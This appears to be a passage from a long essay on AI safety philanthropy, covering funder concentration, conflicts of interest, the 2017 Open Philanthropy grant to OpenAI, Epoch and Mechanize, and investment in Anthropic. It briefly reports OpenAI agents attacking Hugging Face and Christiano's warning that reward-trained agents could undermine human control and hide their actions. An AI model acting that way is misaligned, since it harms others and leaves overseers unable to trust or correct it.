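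Economists sometimes describe concentration by the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce it. This number is found by squaring each funder's share, adding the squares and dividing one by the total, so ten equal funders would score 10. The main AI safety funders scored about 1.8 in 2025 and are projected to score about 2.6 in 2026. That would be a real improvement, but an applicant would still face roughly two or three large funders rather than eleven.

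The share that comes from Moskovitz and Tuna is harder to estimate. Some of the money that Coefficient Giving directs for other donors may go to AI, but Moskovitz also gives elsewhere, including to the new Lightcone Commons. The couple also has influence beyond their donations because Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, as Stanford PACS notes.

When funding is concentrated, people keep their complaints to themselves. Linch, who was then helping to run one of the few funders, listed accountability among the advantages of having more of them, because people may be scared to offer justified criticism when there are only a few.

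The grantmakers also have similar careers. In 2025 Green-Lowe reviewed the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of AI safety grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism. One person had spent a decade as a fundraising executive at mainstream nonprofits, three had a few years as team leaders or front-line staff, and two had briefly held charity jobs that seemed unrelated to grantmaking. He described a typical grantmaker as someone who had done some AI safety research, worked at a small effective altruist organization, joined a funder and risen to run a team there.

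Profiles can be incomplete, and Green-Lowe offered to correct any omissions. He also left out some funders, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock created. Still, the pattern he found is strong enough that a few missing jobs wouldn't change it much.

The grantmakers' similar backgrounds are better evidence of shared assumptions than of favoritism. People who all learned grantmaking from each other may never come across a method that other foundations take for granted, such as a scoring rubric. Green-Lowe also estimated that the grantmaking teams had four academic thinkers for every political advocate, and he suspected that this made them more comfortable with research than with lobbying. But he counted three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance overall, so the grantmakers were only slightly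 more academic than the people they funded. Their backgrounds may simply reflect the field, or the grantmakers may have helped to shape the field by funding more people like themselves.

People also move between funders, grantees and AI companies. Karnofsky went from running Open Philanthropy to working at Anthropic, and Joe Carlsmith made the same move in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on life sciences. Campos and Schiff describe similar links from earlier years. Dario Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano led safety work at OpenAI at different times. Amodei then co-founded Anthropic, while Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that incubated an organization to evaluate AI companies' systems.

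Grantees such as BlueDot Impact are becoming funders too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the movement, plans to give $10 million to newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*).

These examples show that the paths exist, but not how many people take them. A count would need to cover everyone who left a funder, including those who went to a university or a bank. Moves like these are also common in other specialized fields, and a grantmaker who has never worked on AI safety would have trouble judging the work. But a grantmaker who hopes to work at a company or a grantee later may be reluctant to offend it now.

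### Critics outside the movement

Most of this criticism comes from people who share the funders' aim of making AI safe, but critics without that aim have drawn broader conclusions from the same funding.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has for years mapped the groups that warn of catastrophe from AI. Her October 2026 map totals $2.879 billion in funding, about 71% of it (roughly $2 billion) from Coefficient Giving. That percentage is close to Coefficient Giving's share of the main funders' giving in 2025. But the total combines past and projected grants, so it is neither a record of past spending nor an annual budget. Including projected grants also affects the percentage, because Coefficient Giving's share is likely to fall in 2026.

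In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced this claim to an earlier version of Weiss-Blatt's work, which found that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The donors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Weiss-Blatt named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor and called the result a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one.

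It is well documented that a few donors supply most of the money and that Open Philanthropy was the largest. Sacks inferred the rest of his claim from a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money." But the two countries also differ in their media, their politics and their recent economic growth, so a single comparison cannot isolate the effect of grants. Sacks would have a better case if, for example, Americans who had seen grant-funded campaigns had become more worried than similar Americans who had not. He also had a stake in the argument, as an investor who wanted very little regulation of AI.

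Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the dangers these donors talk about most. If he is right, a campaign to frighten the public about extinction has achieved little for the money spent. He also pointed out that the hundreds of university labs, nonprofits and blogs on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language without necessarily coordinating. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that AI had enormous potential but posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view.

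Neither reply addresses the most plausible part of Weiss-Blatt's criticism, which is that organizations can depend on the same funder without coordinating. Two grantees that have never spoken may both avoid a topic because they expect the funder to dislike it, and a journalist who treats them as independent will overestimate how much agreement there is.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

A related worry is that some funders of AI safety groups are getting richer from investments in the companies those groups scrutinize. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part, though not through Open Philanthropy.

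Bass (2026), a critic of the AI safety movement, claims that Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, where they now make up most of the portfolio. By Bass's figures, the shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. If this is right, the 5% annual payout required of foundations would be $385 million on these shares alone, almost as much as Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. If the shares then lost 80% of their value, the required payout on them would drop to $77 million.

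Bass goes further and claims that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is on Anthropic's payroll because it depends on donors whose fortunes rise and fall with Anthropic's. He thinks the same donors pay groups such as Tarbell to spread alarm, which creates demand for METR's evaluations and eventually for regulations that favor Anthropic.

Even if Bass's facts are right, "payroll" is the wrong word, because a shareholder's donation is not a payment by the company. Shares held by a foundation also can't legally make Moskovitz personally richer. But grantees could hope for more money if Anthropic did well, so they might hesitate to recommend something that would sharply reduce its value, such as a long pause in AI development. If Bass is right, evaluators in this position will judge Anthropic less harshly than its rivals, and somebody could check whether they do.

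The case of SaferAI provides a little evidence on this. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical article, reports that SaferAI's main funder, Tallinn, is an observer on Anthropic's board, and that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on technical projects, including its rating methods. The article concedes that three downgrades suggest the ratings are not simply friendly, but argues that the arrangement would be a problem however harsh the ratings were. It also argues that in medicine, an institute with similar ties to a drug company would have to disclose them. That is a fair standard, and disclosure would be a very small burden on SaferAI.

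Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. An investor who cares about safety may push a company in a better direction than one who doesn't. But a critic told him that investing in a company also looks like an endorsement and makes it socially harder to speak against the company afterward. The critic added that Anthropic could probably have raised the money from ordinary venture capitalists, in which case Tallinn's investment mattered less to the company than to his own position.

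This dependence is likely to grow. Anthropic went public in the fall of 2026. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The founders' pledges are not legally binding. Berger expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan (2026) concluded in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Her example was Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

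Before an October 2026 strategy meeting, Chen asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One of them reported that Claude had estimated 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher. Another comment was that safety funding may matter much less if AI stalls, which makes its dependence on these companies' value sound less alarming. A donor who holds AI shares has the most to give when AI is advancing fastest, which is probably when the money is most useful. But this argument only addresses how much money is available, not whether the people spending it can criticize its source.

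Coefficient Giving has begun to deal with the problem. It invests in some for-profit companies working on AI safety and biosecurity, and in October 2026 it said it would donate any equity it receives from these investments to a charity that distributes bed nets. By default, neither it nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies it funds. The purpose is to keep Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy "credibly independent," according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

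This is a costly commitment, and outsiders can check whether the charity gets the shares. But it applies to equity that Coefficient Giving receives from now on, so it would not cover Anthropic shares that Moskovitz bought years ago. Coefficient Giving also limits its employees' own investments. They may not trade shares on a restricted list or use confidential information to trade, and the policy also covers bets on prediction markets. The public summary describes rules for team members but does not mention the holdings of the donors whose money they give away.

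### Open calls and new funders

Funders can answer the charge of favoring insiders by pointing to open calls, which let anyone apply. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives, citing critical problems "that no one owns." This broad invitation could reach people whom no grantmaker has met.

But Coefficient Giving still finds most of its AI grants through its own research rather than through applications, and an open call helps strangers only if some of them win grants. Judging this would require knowing how many first-time applicants with no connection to the staff applied, and how many were funded. Without those figures, the public has only anecdotes. Green-Lowe spoke to a senior director at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who had over 15 years' experience in public advocacy and wanted to start an AI safety communications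 project. Open Philanthropy negotiated with him for several weeks and then declined without a detailed explanation. This looks like poor treatment of an outsider, though Open Philanthropy seems to have been vague with insiders too. Apart Research, an existing grantee, has also complained about limited engagement and missed chances to answer the funder's doubts.

New funders give outsiders another place to apply, and some of their founders want to rely less on personal trust. Oliver Habryka, who announced Lightcone Commons in 2026, says in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he wants a funding system that "requires less trust." Anyone can enter his fund's regular rounds. But its first money came partly from Tallinn and Moskovitz, and it uses the same selection process as Tallinn's existing fund.

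Adding funders helps only to the extent that they think independently. Suppose that each of five funders has a 60% chance of overlooking an unusual but excellent project. The chance that all five overlook it is about 8% if they judge separately, but 60% if they all rely on the same adviser. Linch likewise warned that well-coordinated grantmakers may make the same mistakes.

Excluding well-connected reviewers would deprive funders of useful expertise. The person who can tell whether a researcher's result is new may well have worked in the same lab, and a reviewer with no ties to anyone in the field may miss an obvious flaw. This is a better reason to consult people with conflicts of interest than to let them decide. A funder can ask a friend of the applicant for everything they know and give the decision to somebody else, as Coefficient Giving's policy allows. The need for expertise also doesn't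 justify withholding how common such conflicts are, because a funder could publish the number without losing anyone's expertise.

### What a refusal elsewhere can mean

A funder who seeks out applicants it doesn't know also risks what economists call adverse selection, in which the people who come forward are disproportionately those a better-informed funder would avoid. Some proposals are still seeking funding because other funders looked at them closely and refused.

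Linch gave examples, changing details to protect the applicants. One academic sought funding for a promising line of safety research in an area that none of the fund's managers knew. A respected scientist in a neighboring field told Linch that the work was a common line of inquiry, although the application had claimed it was new. Another application used many fashionable terms and had some endorsements from community members, but the endorsements didn't help because the managers, after reading it carefully, couldn't tell how the project differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. Some applicants had already received a grant and produced nothing or only mediocre work, which Linch thought was perhaps the most common reason on his list. Others had a history that worried him, and he gave credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data as an example.

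Other funders later supported many of these projects. Several donors told one of Linch's colleagues that they had funded a project because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would have funded it, but more slowly. In several cases, the fund had already rejected the project.

How much weight a refusal deserves depends on who refused and who applied. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and an established funder accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad. A proposal it has turned down has a 20% chance of being good. But if that funder has trouble recognizing good work by strangers and accepts only half of their good proposals, a stranger's rejected proposal has a 38% chance of being good. The more an established funder favors insiders, the weaker its refusals are as evidence against outsiders' proposals, and the more a new funder can gain by reconsidering those proposals.

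Linch also included a counterexample. He had noticed some minor warning signs about an applicant and begun to investigate, but another grantmaker funded the person first, apparently without the same checks. None of his worries came true. He called the case a good example of the downsides of too much caution.

In the discussion under Linch's post, Chen, who founded Manifund, argued that a funder looking for hits shouldn't worry much about adverse selection. He imagined 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing. Funding all of them would produce a net gain of 600 units. A screening process that removed all four harmful projects but had a 50% chance of rejecting the hit would produce only 500 on average. Chen recognized that careful filtering becomes important if the worst projects are about as bad as the best are good. If two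 projects did 1,000 units of good each and three did 1,000 units of harm each, funding everything would lose 1,000 units, while the same screening process would gain 1,000 on average. His intuition was that the best projects outweigh the worst, but nobody has measured this for AI safety.

Funders could address this by talking to each other. The writer Scott Alexander, who also runs a grants program, suggested a private channel where grantmakers could ask about an applicant. The Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had already been sharing information for about a year, though privacy rules made this difficult for most applications. Chen said that Manifund had checked with other funders on only two of its first 20 or so grants, because each check delays the decision and interrupts somebody's work.

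Linch argued that publishing the reasons for a refusal could embarrass applicants and give too much weight to one fund's subjective view. A commenter called Yellow replied that passing the same judgments around privately could be worse, because the applicant would never see them. Funders who don't know an applicant could then pass one acquaintance's doubtful remark to each other.

Linch proposed that funders should not tell each other that an application fell below their threshold, or pass on opinions of published work that the next funder can read for itself. He thought they should share what they learned about an applicant's character, their view of unpublished results, and what outside experts said about whether the work was new. This would preserve some independence between funders, but the findings he wanted to share are the ones that an applicant unknown to the funders would most need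 a chance to answer.

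## The objection that grants sped up the race to build AI

Chen's imaginary portfolios included harmful projects, but defenders of hits-based giving more often describe a failed grant as wasted money. An AI safety grant can do worse than waste money if it helps someone build more powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control it.

Suppose a grant has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is +10. If it also has a 5% chance of doing 300 units of harm, the expected value is 0.1 × 100 − 0.05 × 300, or −5, and the funder should refuse it. The answer depends heavily on the chance of harm, which nobody can estimate precisely. If that chance is 3% instead of 5%, the expected value is +1 and the funder should make the grant.

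Experience may not correct a bad estimate. A funder who makes twenty unrelated grants like this one will do 100 units of net harm on average, but there is a 36% chance that none of them does any harm. In that case, the funder will probably see a couple of hits and many harmless failures, and conclude that the policy is working.

Open Philanthropy made its most disputed AI grant under its 2016 principles, which did not yet require a project's worst plausible outcome to be acceptable.

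### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In early 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory little more than a year old. It asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed something much broader. It would recommend $30 million in unrestricted support over three years, and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

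Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected most of the grant's benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, not the money. It wanted to be close to an organization outside academia and government that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind seemed to fit best. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

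Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He would encourage research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn how the field worked, so it could respond to events that nobody could plan for ten years ahead. It had earlier disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely, but it was no longer aware of any clear disagreements.

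Open Philanthropy gave hits-based reasoning for the grant, writing that it was generally willing to spend a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large impact. It added that communicating its full thinking about the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult."

The page ended with a disclosure that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

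Open Philanthropy set three questions to answer later: whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to the funder's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI research groups, and how far the funder and OpenAI's leaders agreed about the main risks. Staff planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years, before any renewal. They would then ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

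These were good questions, and the answer to the first could easily have been embarrassing. But the grant page still describes the reviews as plans and gives no results. When someone later asked in an online discussion where Karnofsky had assessed the grant, another participant replied with a passage from a podcast interview. If staff carried out the three-year review, publishing its findings would help outsiders more than almost anything else Open Philanthropy could publish about its early AI work.

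### Was it reasonable at the time?

Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important. By 2026 the company was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. A funder who sees early that a small lab may shape a dangerous technology has a good reason to want a say in how the lab operates.

However, the public case for the grant had a large gap. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art, but the grant page does not discuss whether $30 million might speed that work up. Open Philanthropy even expected general support for OpenAI to be "likely beneficial on its own." One critic wondered whether it wrote this to avoid offending a grantee, and OpenAI's staff did review the page before publication. Grantmakers may well have weighed the danger in private. But faster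 progress toward transformative AI is an obvious worst case to consider when funding an organization that is trying to build it.

The advice was also less independent than it should have been. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best fits, and at least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. Those employees knew the lab well and may have been right. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI labs and safety organizations but did not report whether any of them objected.

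Critics have pointed out that Dario and Daniela Amodei became vice presidents of OpenAI after the grant, which may have helped them raise money when they co-founded its rival Anthropic. The timing does not show that the grant led to the promotions or that Karnofsky expected it to. The more reasonable complaint is that people with ties this close cannot reliably tell whether those ties have affected their judgment, especially when a decision could sensibly go either way.

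Hoffman made a different objection within weeks of the announcement. Donors had pledged about $1 billion to OpenAI, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million was only about 3% of OpenAI's eventual funding, and some people thought Open Philanthropy had bought a board seat cheaply. Hoffman thought the price was low because OpenAI was also getting Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He worried that someone deciding a year later how to help with AI safety would see OpenAI on the list of safety grants, notice that the other safety groups on the list had not criticized it, and conclude that everyone approved.

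A commenter replied that OpenAI hardly needed the endorsement, since it had famous founders and was already hiring whomever it wanted. Another pointed out that pledged money has not yet been received, so $30 million might matter a good deal. Hoffman answered that this would make things worse, because Open Philanthropy would then be substantially enlarging an organization he believed was increasing the risk.

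The commenter was right about the pledges. Fortune (2024) reports, citing OpenAI, that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If the total was around $135 million, Open Philanthropy supplied about 22% of it. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so a $10 million installment would have covered nearly a third of that year's costs. Hoffman underestimated how much the money mattered, so his second argument is stronger than his first.

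Seeking influence over OpenAI was still a defensible bet in 2017, but Open Philanthropy did much less to protect that influence than to gain it. It announced no conditions on how OpenAI would spend the money, no power to block decisions, and no right to keep a board seat after the three-year grant ended.

### What the board seat achieved

An email made public through Musk's lawsuit suggests that Karnofsky did try to use his position. By September 2017, OpenAI's leaders were negotiating with Musk over turning it into a for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, a go-between in the talks, told Musk what she had heard from Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive. According to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered substantially more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman suggested a figure of $100 million, though Karnofsky had made no firm commitment.

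This is secondhand, and Altman may have had his own reasons for mentioning another donor to Musk. But Zilis wrote it down at the time, and it concerns one of OpenAI's most consequential decisions. The prospect of more money was relevant because, as OpenAI has since written, two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, preferred a for-profit company but were open to continuing as a nonprofit if it could raise enough. OpenAI also says the talks with Musk collapsed that month because it would not give him absolute control.

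Karnofsky at most helped to postpone the change, because OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company inside the nonprofit in March 2019, while he was still a director. A draft of the announcement limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, left the nonprofit's board in charge, and barred directors with a financial stake from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A safety-minded director would probably have wanted protections like these, but the emails do not show who asked for them.

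Someone who had reviewed the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky described his role as making room for safety and governance concerns and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. The same person admitted that it is hard to show what difference any one director makes. That is fair, but Open Philanthropy had justified an exceptionally large grant by the difference it expected one director to make.

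Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped launch Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had disclosed the relationship four years earlier. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board the same year, and some observers have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her.

In November 2023 Toner and three other directors fired Altman. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to fire him, lost their board seats. According to Fortune (2025), investors told Altman that they never wanted the nonprofit's board to put their money at risk again.

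Critics of the 2017 grant say it bought very little influence, because the board could not remove Altman as chief executive even after voting to do so. A defender replied that prediction markets had briefly shown a plausible chance that Altman would stay out. If he had, the same critics might have called the grant a triumph. This is a sound warning against judging a bet by its result. But the failure also showed that a board's legal powers are worth much less if the staff and investors can leave, which a funder could have considered in 2017.

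Testimony from Musk's trial in the spring of 2026 is harder for the grant's defenders to explain. Jurors heard from both Toner and McCauley, Fortune (2026) reports. Toner testified that the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from social media and described a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight, according to the Daily Journal. ChatGPT came out after Karnofsky had left, so her testimony does not show what he was told. But Open Philanthropy's plan depended on someone on the board knowing what OpenAI was doing in time to influence it.

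Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, also answered questions under oath about the episode, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* is public. He testified that over the following weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. He was very unhappy about the idea, while Toner struck him as the most supportive. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. People who suspect a network of insiders see confirmation in this, since Karnofsky's wife was Anthropic's president. The directors may equally have wanted managers who cared about safety, and Sutskever was giving one participant's recollection two years later. (The judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the case was about what OpenAI owed Musk and did not test whether the grant had worked.)

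Some defenders credit the grant for OpenAI's growing interest in alignment. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment research over four years, and one defender thought this showed the grant had been worth the money. A skeptic pointed out that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, a fifth of its 2023 computing power would be less than 0.1% of its total in 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team doing this research in 2024. Nobody has traced the promise to Karnofsky's board seat, which he gave up in 2021.

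Christiano, one of the housemates in the 2017 disclosure, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 without a donor having to pay for his seat. California's attorney general had required OpenAI to add a director who was not also on the for-profit company's board, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*. Only two of the 11 directors now meet that description. The site suggests that OpenAI wanted good publicity after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Hoffman had a similar suspicion about Karnofsky's appointment nine years earlier.

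In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) tried to prevent that interpretation. He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at about 15% over the next three years, and he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask in 2020 whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk. Christiano's statement suggests that even someone sympathetic enough to join was still uncertain of the answer in 2026.

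On this evidence, the grant probably had some influence on OpenAI for a few years, and little of it seems to have lasted.

### Whether the money sped up AI

A critic of the grant compared OpenAI's early research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough impressive enough to attract much larger investors. With the roughly $105 million from everyone else, OpenAI would have had a 65% chance of at least one breakthrough. Open Philanthropy's $30 million would have raised the chance to 74%. The 1% figure is invented, but the comparison shows how a fairly modest grant could have mattered before the big investors arrived.

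The nine-point gain disappears if other donors would have supplied the money. The person who reviewed the correspondence, who had also sat on the board of another AI lab, saw essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to get started without the grant. They thought other donors might have supplied the money, but that OpenAI would more likely have run short sooner, and so raised funds and created its for-profit company earlier. If they are right, the grant may have slightly delayed OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure.

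Grant money can't have delayed OpenAI's for-profit company by much. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, yet OpenAI announced the company three months later. By then its leaders wanted far more than philanthropists were offering. Musk had told them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed billions every year.

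The grant may have affected the race more by encouraging people to work at OpenAI. One defender of the grant imagined it had made AI progress 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, and called this an amazingly good trade. On a ten-year path to advanced AI, 0.001% is less than an hour. A skeptic thought even a 0.1% speed-up, just under four days, might do more harm than the extra focus on alignment did good, but was so unsure that a decent counterargument could have changed their mind.

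Another defender thought the grant's effect on people could be much larger. They guessed that effective altruists working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though most of them were not there because of the grant. If the grant was responsible for 1% of that speedup, it brought advanced AI forward by two to eleven days, and if it was responsible for 10%, by two and a half weeks to nearly four months. A researcher could narrow this range by asking OpenAI's early employees whether Open Philanthropy's involvement influenced their decision to join. This would cost little compared with the grant, and it would also test Hoffman's worry about endorsement.

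Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2023, before the board fired Altman. He agreed that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than the company that would have taken its place. He also insisted that the grant was a separate question from OpenAI's overall effect on the world, because much of its purpose was to take part in early decisions. (The published transcript garbles the sentence in which he ranked it against his other grants.)

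Karnofsky said that every philanthropist has unintended effects, and he did not promise to avoid harm at all costs. He said the important thing is to look hard for the downsides beforehand, and he thought it irresponsible to enter a field on a mistaken theory when a little more homework would have exposed the mistake. This standard is sensible, but it concerns how carefully the funder investigated, and the public write-up to which Karnofsky referred listeners for his thinking does not explain how he weighed the danger of speeding up AI.

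The grant's effect on the pace of AI remains unknown. The direct effect of the money was probably small, but the effect on recruitment could easily have been larger, and nobody has measured it.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $4,132,488 over two years for Epoch AI. The grant was meant to help people understand the pace of AI progress and forecast its economic effects, according to a copy of the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* records an earlier grant of $188,558 for what Open Philanthropy called "worldview investigations" about AI.

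That spring Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch, launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do people's jobs. Its stated goal is to automate the whole economy. Many people who worry about AI risk thought that former employees of a safety grantee were speeding up the technology the grants were meant to make safer.

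One critic accused Mechanize's founders of "basically" taking Open Philanthropy's money to develop a startup idea. Asked for a source, the critic cited Epoch's dependence on Open Philanthropy and a claim in a tweet that the founders had done closely related work at Epoch. The critic had tried to confirm that Epoch had such a project but could not. The documented grants went to Epoch, and there is no record of a grant to Mechanize. Open Philanthropy did help pay for the years in which the founders learned about automation and built their reputations, and they were free to use both elsewhere.

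The departures were also less surprising than some reactions suggested. Barnett had been very open about his unconventional views on AI risk, and Epoch's leadership had said publicly that its staff were not especially worried about many of the usual dangers. One observer concluded that people had assumed an organization working near AI safety must share the movement's concerns, and advised funders to study the whole organization as well as the proposal.

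That advice applies especially to a hits-based funder, who bets on people and attaches few conditions. But funding only researchers who share the funder's fears would be a mistake. If everyone who measures AI progress is already convinced that it is dangerous, outsiders will have good reason to doubt the measurements. Coefficient Giving's later $68 million commitment suggests that it still values Epoch's research highly.

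Some critics worry more about Epoch's ordinary work than about its former employees. Epoch created FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI models. The test shows the public how capable the models are, but it also shows AI companies where their models fall short and gives them a target to train toward. A funder should count that as a downside of the grant even if nobody ever leaves Epoch to start a company.

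### Investing in Anthropic

Tallinn and Moskovitz backed Anthropic as private investors who could hope to get their money back many times over, not as grantmakers. But they relied on a similar argument, that people who care about safety should have influence inside the companies that build AI.

In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach divides Anthropic's founding argument into two parts. The first is that powerful AI is coming whether or not careful developers help build it, so they should be at the frontier. The second is that if careful developers compete on safety, their rivals will have to improve too, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top." Dubach thinks the first part has held up better than the second. By February 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

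In Semafor's 2023 article *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care." Suppose Anthropic would have raised its $124 million in 2021 anyway. A safety-minded investor who supplies $50 million of that adds nothing to Anthropic's budget but takes the place of someone less concerned about safety. If the displaced investor puts the $50 million into property, AI development is no faster and Anthropic has a better shareholder. If the displaced investor puts it into a rival AI company, the industry has $50 million more. And if Anthropic would otherwise have struggled to raise the full amount, the safety-minded investor has directly helped to create another competitor.

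Nobody can observe which of these happened. Other investors were eager to back AI companies in later years, but in 2021 Anthropic was new and had no product, so it is less certain that someone else would have funded it.

Anthropic's financial success does not settle the question either. In ordinary venture capital, it would be the kind of hit that pays for a hundred failures. For an investor who wanted to make AI safer, the company's growth means that a developer with safety-minded founders now has great influence, but also that another powerful company is racing to build better models.

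In 2023, after putting more than $100 million into over 100 startups in the hope of steering the technology toward safety, Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed." He complained of a gap between private concern and public resistance to any steps that would address the problem. His strategy included DeepMind and many smaller companies as well as Anthropic, so his admission does not prove that investing in Anthropic was a mistake. Still, few funders in this field have so plainly called one of their own strategies a failure. On a later episode of the podcast Manifold, which still introduced him as an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, he warned that AI may come to need no humans at all.

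### Safety research that made better products

Some of the research safety funders wanted has also made AI more profitable. In 2017 Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI from human feedback. People choose the better of two examples of a system's behavior, and the system learns to behave in ways people prefer. Christiano and others hoped the method would help align more powerful systems. OpenAI later used it to turn language models, which only continue a piece of text, into the assistant it released as ChatGPT.

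A funder who counts useful safety techniques would call this a hit, while a critic focused on commercial breakthroughs would call it a disaster because ChatGPT set off much of the investment that followed. Open Philanthropy's general support went into the budget that funded this research, but nobody can say which dollars paid for it.

A common defense is that companies would soon have invented the method anyway, because customers want assistants that do what they ask. If so, the research did little to speed up the race, but it also added little to safety beyond what would have happened anyway, which makes it a weak example of what philanthropy can achieve. A safety funder can do more good with less risk by funding work that no company would pay for, such as looking for evidence that a popular model is dangerous.

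The technique has also raised new worries. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that developers now train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done. Human feedback is only one source of that reward, and he was describing the industry's current methods, not disowning his earlier work. Still, someone judging the 2017 research could reasonably have reached a different verdict in each of 2019, 2023 and 2026.

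### The money, the seat and the counterfactual

Funders accused of speeding up AI often reply that their money is tiny beside the industry's. That is plainly true today and was mostly true in 2017. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated in an email to Musk that DeepMind's operating expenses were about $250 million in 2016. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was therefore about 4% of one competitor's budget.

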